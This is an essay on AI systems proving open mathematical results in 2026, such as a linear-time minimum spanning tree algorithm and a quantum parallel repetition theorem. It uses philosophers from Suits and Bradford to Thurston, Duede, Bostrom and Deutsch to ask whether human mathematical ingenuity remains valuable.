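*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model was the first to prove a result about quantum parallel repetition that Yuen had worked on. The proof starts where his earlier paper stopped and adds techniques that he thinks experts in other fields probably know. Yuen writes that he might check the calculations in an afternoon but would still not know why anyone would have tried that approach. He spent an hour questioning ChatGPT about it and came away frustrated, but he was also in awe and looked forward to learning the answers to other problems he had worked on.

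### An algorithm that people tidied up

A paper from November 2026 solves an old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network, and it describes precisely what was left for its authors to do. Suppose a company wants to link some towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. It can sort the links by cost and go through them from the cheapest, adding each one unless its towns are already connected. This gives the cheapest possible network, but sorting m links takes about m log m steps.

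Researchers spent decades trying to get the running time down to a fixed multiple of m. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois list a randomised algorithm that managed it in 1995. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found a deterministic one that missed by only a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most 4 for any network that could exist. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that is, to within a constant factor, as fast as any deterministic method that works by comparing costs, but they couldn't determine how fast that was.

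On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm. The open problem was about methods that compare costs, so the result implies that Pettie and Ramachandran's 24-year-old algorithm also takes linear time, which no one had known. Aaronson quotes the paper's statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them.

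This result won't make laying cable cheaper, because Chazelle's algorithm was already within a factor of about 4 of linear, apart from constants. The result is valuable almost entirely because people now know something they had wanted to know. Simplifying and clarifying the proof may therefore be worth more than it sounds, since few people would learn much from a proof they couldn't follow.

### Verifying and explaining, until next year

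Russell Impagliazzo now expects AI to do most of the solving in research and leave people the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining, but only "until next year". The same researchers used to do both, he said in an AFP interview published in The Standard after an AI system refuted the exponential time hypothesis. He would have preferred a person to refute it, someone who could describe their thinking and whose hand he could shake.

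Ramamohan Paturi, his co-author on the hypothesis, was more hopeful. He thinks people can still shape the frontier of research, and would encourage students to join the field and develop their own judgment. Ryan Williams called it a major revolution and said the field was "absolutely worth going into".

None of the three offered much evidence about what machines will be unable to do. Moshkovitz's experience gives Impagliazzo some support, because GPT-6 Astra could already pull together claims scattered across OpenAI's paper. Yuen's hour with ChatGPT suggests explaining was still difficult for AI in August. But a month before OpenAI's proof, he had tried GPT-5.5 on his problem and it had made little progress, so one summer's failures are weak evidence about the next year.

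### Three meanings of "redundant"

People who say that machines will make human ingenuity redundant could mean that nobody needs it to get the result, that nobody will pay for it, or that it is no longer worth exercising.

Whether people are needed depends on what counts as the result. If someone wants the best move in a Go position, they should use KataGo. If they want to know which of two people plays better, the two have to play each other, and using KataGo would be cheating. In mathematics, we no longer need people to prove many of the theorems they used to prove. Aaronson doesn't expect to be "actually needed to prove" a theorem ever again. But if we want people to understand a theorem, they have to take part, if only as learners.

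Pay has held up well for the best Go players. Shin earned 250 million won, about $170,000, for three games against KataGo, and won a car. Sponsors and fans have always paid to watch a person find good moves, which anyone can now get from a free program. Lee wrote on Google's website in 2024 that Go became even more popular in Korea after his match, though Google would want to publish that (Lee (2024), in *8 years later*). Neither example shows how less famous professionals or teachers have fared.

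Few people would pay to watch someone prove a theorem. Governments pay for mathematics partly because they want the results, and they could buy those from an AI company instead. Teaching and explaining look like safer sources of income for now. A post on the blog feed Planet Musings argues that mathematicians are unlikely to lose their jobs while universities still need people to teach mathematics, but that they will have to find a new purpose. When an Anthropic model found the crucial idea for two record-breaking algorithms in October, the company paid Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write and announce a readable version. How long such work lasts depends on whether Impagliazzo is right.

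Whether the work is worth doing depends on more than pay. Lee could have kept earning money from Go, but he didn't want to, and millions of people play without being paid. A commenter under bq's post pointed out that loving Go because you might become the best in the world is different from loving it because you enjoy playing with people. Machines took only the first reason away from Lee, though he would say they also changed the game he had loved as an art.

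### Games in utopia

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts a rule against carrying it there, because following the rule makes golf possible.

Suits imagines a utopia in which machines provide whatever people want and scientists have already discovered everything. He concludes that people would have nothing left to do but play games. One of his characters wants to keep doing research, even though the answers are already in the computers. The character could choose not to look them up, but his research would then be a game, like solving a crossword without looking at the solution.

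Go has always been a game, so AlphaGo did not change its purpose. Mathematics was partly a game too, because many mathematicians enjoy the struggle, but they also wanted to find out what nobody knew. If Claude can prove a theorem in three hours, a mathematician who spends three years on it without help has accepted an unnecessary obstacle. Aaronson compares his field to a hunter-gatherer who sees a resort hotel built next door and decides to run wilderness retreats for the tourists.

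Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives a reason to think such efforts are still valuable. She argues that an achievement is a difficult process through which someone competently produces a result. A process is difficult if it takes a lot of intense effort, which depends on who is doing it. Lifting 100 kilograms is hard for most people, even though a forklift can do it easily. In her view, achievements are valuable largely because people exercise their will and reason in them, and people can still do that when machines do better.

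Her condition about competence requires a person to understand well enough how their actions bring about the result, which explains why asking an AI system for a proof is usually not much of an achievement. Someone who types in a conjecture and gets back a proof they can't read lacks that understanding. Khanna, Putterman and Song follow much the same principle when they claim credit for the checking and simplifying they did themselves but not for the ideas.

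But Bradford's account would also count a great deal of effort as valuable, even ten years spent memorising a telephone directory, which takes plenty of will and some reason. Bradford can answer that a good result adds to an achievement's value, and that richer tasks use more of a person's abilities. That helps explain why people would rather play Go than memorise directories. It also implies that proving a known theorem lacks some of the value of proving it first.

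### Understanding as the aim

In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians' success depends on whether they help people understand mathematics, not on how many theorems they prove. He thought that people who complained about the first computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that few of them doubted that it was.

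Thurston once got so far ahead of other mathematicians in one field that they began to avoid it. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years people were advising students to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought it still had good problems, but his proofs were hard for newcomers to follow, and other mathematicians wanted to share his way of thinking. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put much more effort into explaining the background, and many people joined him.

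That story gives some hope that a subject can survive a large number of unreadable proofs if somebody explains them well. It is also a warning, because the foliation theorists left the field even though Thurston was only one man and was willing to answer questions.

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published an open letter defending the values of the mathematical community. Aaronson endorsed it because he wants human understanding to remain at the centre of mathematics, although he noted that it contains no clear demand. He also asks why anyone would train for years just to check and explain "gargantuan arguments" from AI companies. Thurston's view gives a reason to value the explanations, but that may not be enough to make a young person want to spend a career writing them.

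If machines become better than people at explaining, people won't be needed for that either. But people will still have to understand things for themselves, just as someone who wants to speak French has to learn it, however good translation programs are.

### Whose creativity?

The philosopher Eamon Duede thinks something may be lost even when AI solves a problem creatively. Duede's *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* starts with the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. A computer that adds the numbers one at a time gets the same answer without using any pattern. Duede uses the term "disciplinary creativity" for approaches that creatively apply a field's own expertise to a problem its experts value.

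Duede compares two computer-assisted results. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that every map of a certain general kind must contain an arrangement from a finite list, and used a computer to check that none of these could occur in a smallest map needing more than four colours. Duede thinks the computer only carried out their mathematical idea.

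Duede's other case is about cap sets. There are 6,561 lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a selection of these lists in which no three different lists add up, digit by digit, to multiples of 3. Using only the lists made of 0s and 1s gives a cap set of 256. Mathematicians had found one of 496, and in 2023 a Google DeepMind system called FunSearch found one of 512. FunSearch worked much like its successor, AlphaEvolve, and ran for about a million rounds. Its language model had no special training in mathematics, and only the evaluator contained anything about cap sets. The same system could work on quite different problems. He concludes that this was creative, perhaps as engineering, but that it displaced mathematical creativity and could make scientific work less valuable to the people who do it.

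The contrast is slightly less sharp than he suggests. Jordan Ellenberg, a member of the FunSearch team, had helped prove the best known upper limit on the size of cap sets. The researchers also chose the general form of the program, which added lists one at a time in order of priority, and the model wrote the rule for setting the priorities.

The displacement Duede describes also looks different in 2026, because mathematical ideas matter as much as before but may no longer come from mathematicians. Yuen says OpenAI's proof builds on his own theorem and on techniques from other branches of mathematics. That fits Duede's definition of disciplinary creativity quite well, except that a machine supplied much of the creativity.

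### When even practice is unnecessary

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further than most writers about automation. He uses "shallow redundancy" for a world where machines take people's jobs but people can still cook, exercise, learn and bring up children. Under "deep redundancy", they wouldn't need to make an effort for any of those things either. A drug could keep them fit, and a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains.

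This is a problem for anyone who relies on Thurston. If people could come to fully understand the Riemann hypothesis overnight, Thurston's aim would be a reason to do that instead of studying for ten years. Nobody can do this now, and it may never be possible, but the example shows that the value of understanding something is separate from the value of working it out.

Bostrom replies that people could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as in a game. And some purposes would still need a particular person. If a friend wants a poem from you, a better one from a machine wouldn't meet the request. The people who paid to see Shin play also wanted a particular person. Mathematicians could have such purposes too, if enough of their colleagues cared about how other people think. Impagliazzo does, and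 he says that a solver's thought process is often more valuable than the solution.

### Is chosen difficulty enough?

Suits himself saw that a difficulty someone could remove at any time may feel arbitrary. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people in utopia decide that life isn't worth living if they are only playing games. They begin to persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than machine-made ones and that solved scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the machines.

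People accept some arbitrary difficulties without deceiving themselves. A helicopter landed on the summit of Everest in 2005, and climbers still walk up. They know there is an easier way, but it would not give them what they want. A good game also offers more than obstacles. The rules of Go are arbitrary, but their consequences are deep enough to have occupied people for more than two thousand years.

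This answers the objection for people who mainly enjoyed working on problems, but not for those who wanted to be the first to discover the answer. Aaronson can imagine a day when people do mathematics only for exercise, recreation or competition, like chess, and he isn't ready for it. He sees at most a tiny market for human-made "certified organic theorems".

A more serious objection is that people can use ingenuity to cure diseases, which games can't do. A medical researcher might enjoy the puzzle, but the work is important because patients get better. If a machine can find the treatment instead, the researcher could take up Go, but it would be a poor substitute because it doesn't help patients.

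Most of the value of a cure goes to patients, who lose nothing when a machine finds it and gain if it comes sooner. It would be wrong to delay a treatment so that a person could have the satisfaction of discovering it, just as it would be wrong to bring back smallpox so that doctors could fight it. Aaronson makes a similar point about mathematics. When the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", he replied that the group had given no reason why holding back would benefit the public.

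The researcher still loses something, though. Many people want others to need their work, and no game can replace that, because a game ends when its players stop caring about it. The objection shows that Suits's utopia would lack a kind of value people have now, but not that they should keep diseases or open problems to preserve it.

### Will there always be new problems?

The physicist David Deutsch would reject Suits's utopia for a different reason: nobody could ever finish finding things out. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that problems are soluble but also inevitable, because every solution raises new ones. The autumn's results fit this pattern. Now that the exponential time hypothesis is known to be false, for example, researchers have to work out which of the limits they derived from it still hold.

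The theorists Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra made a related argument in a guest post on Aaronson's blog. They imagine that in 1965 someone had a magic machine that could determine whether any problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. People would still have wanted to know why some problems have one and others don't, they argue, and the theory of NP-completeness would still have been a great discovery. They expect people to go on supplying definitions, questions and theories while AI proves the theorems. To encourage this, they want leading conferences to accept short papers that introduce new concepts and come with a Lean certificate instead of a written proof.

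Deutsch's argument doesn't rule out machines solving the new problems too, since an endless supply of problems is as available to machines as to people. Kothari and his colleagues admit that AI might come up with good definitions and that the next generation of models may be able to do what they propose.

Deutsch also replies that people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain, so machines could surpass them only in speed and memory, which people could extend with technology. Even if he is right, speed matters a great deal. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean. A person who read one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 140 years to finish it. A much shorter proof may be found, but quite possibly by a machine.

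People keep some say over which problems matter to them. As the three theorists put it, "we get to decide what objects we choose to observe". A machine could suggest a better question than any person would have thought of, and people could still find it dull. However, choosing problems takes less ingenuity than solving them.

A new problem also can't immediately replace an old one. Yuen spent days, nights and weekends in graduate school on the question that OpenAI's model settled, and says he wouldn't trade that time for anything. It taught him that he could solve hard problems other people cared about. He wonders what will happen once AI has answered the handful of problems he has thought about for the last 15 years. He writes that he likes plenty of others, but "it's not so easy to find a favorite problem".
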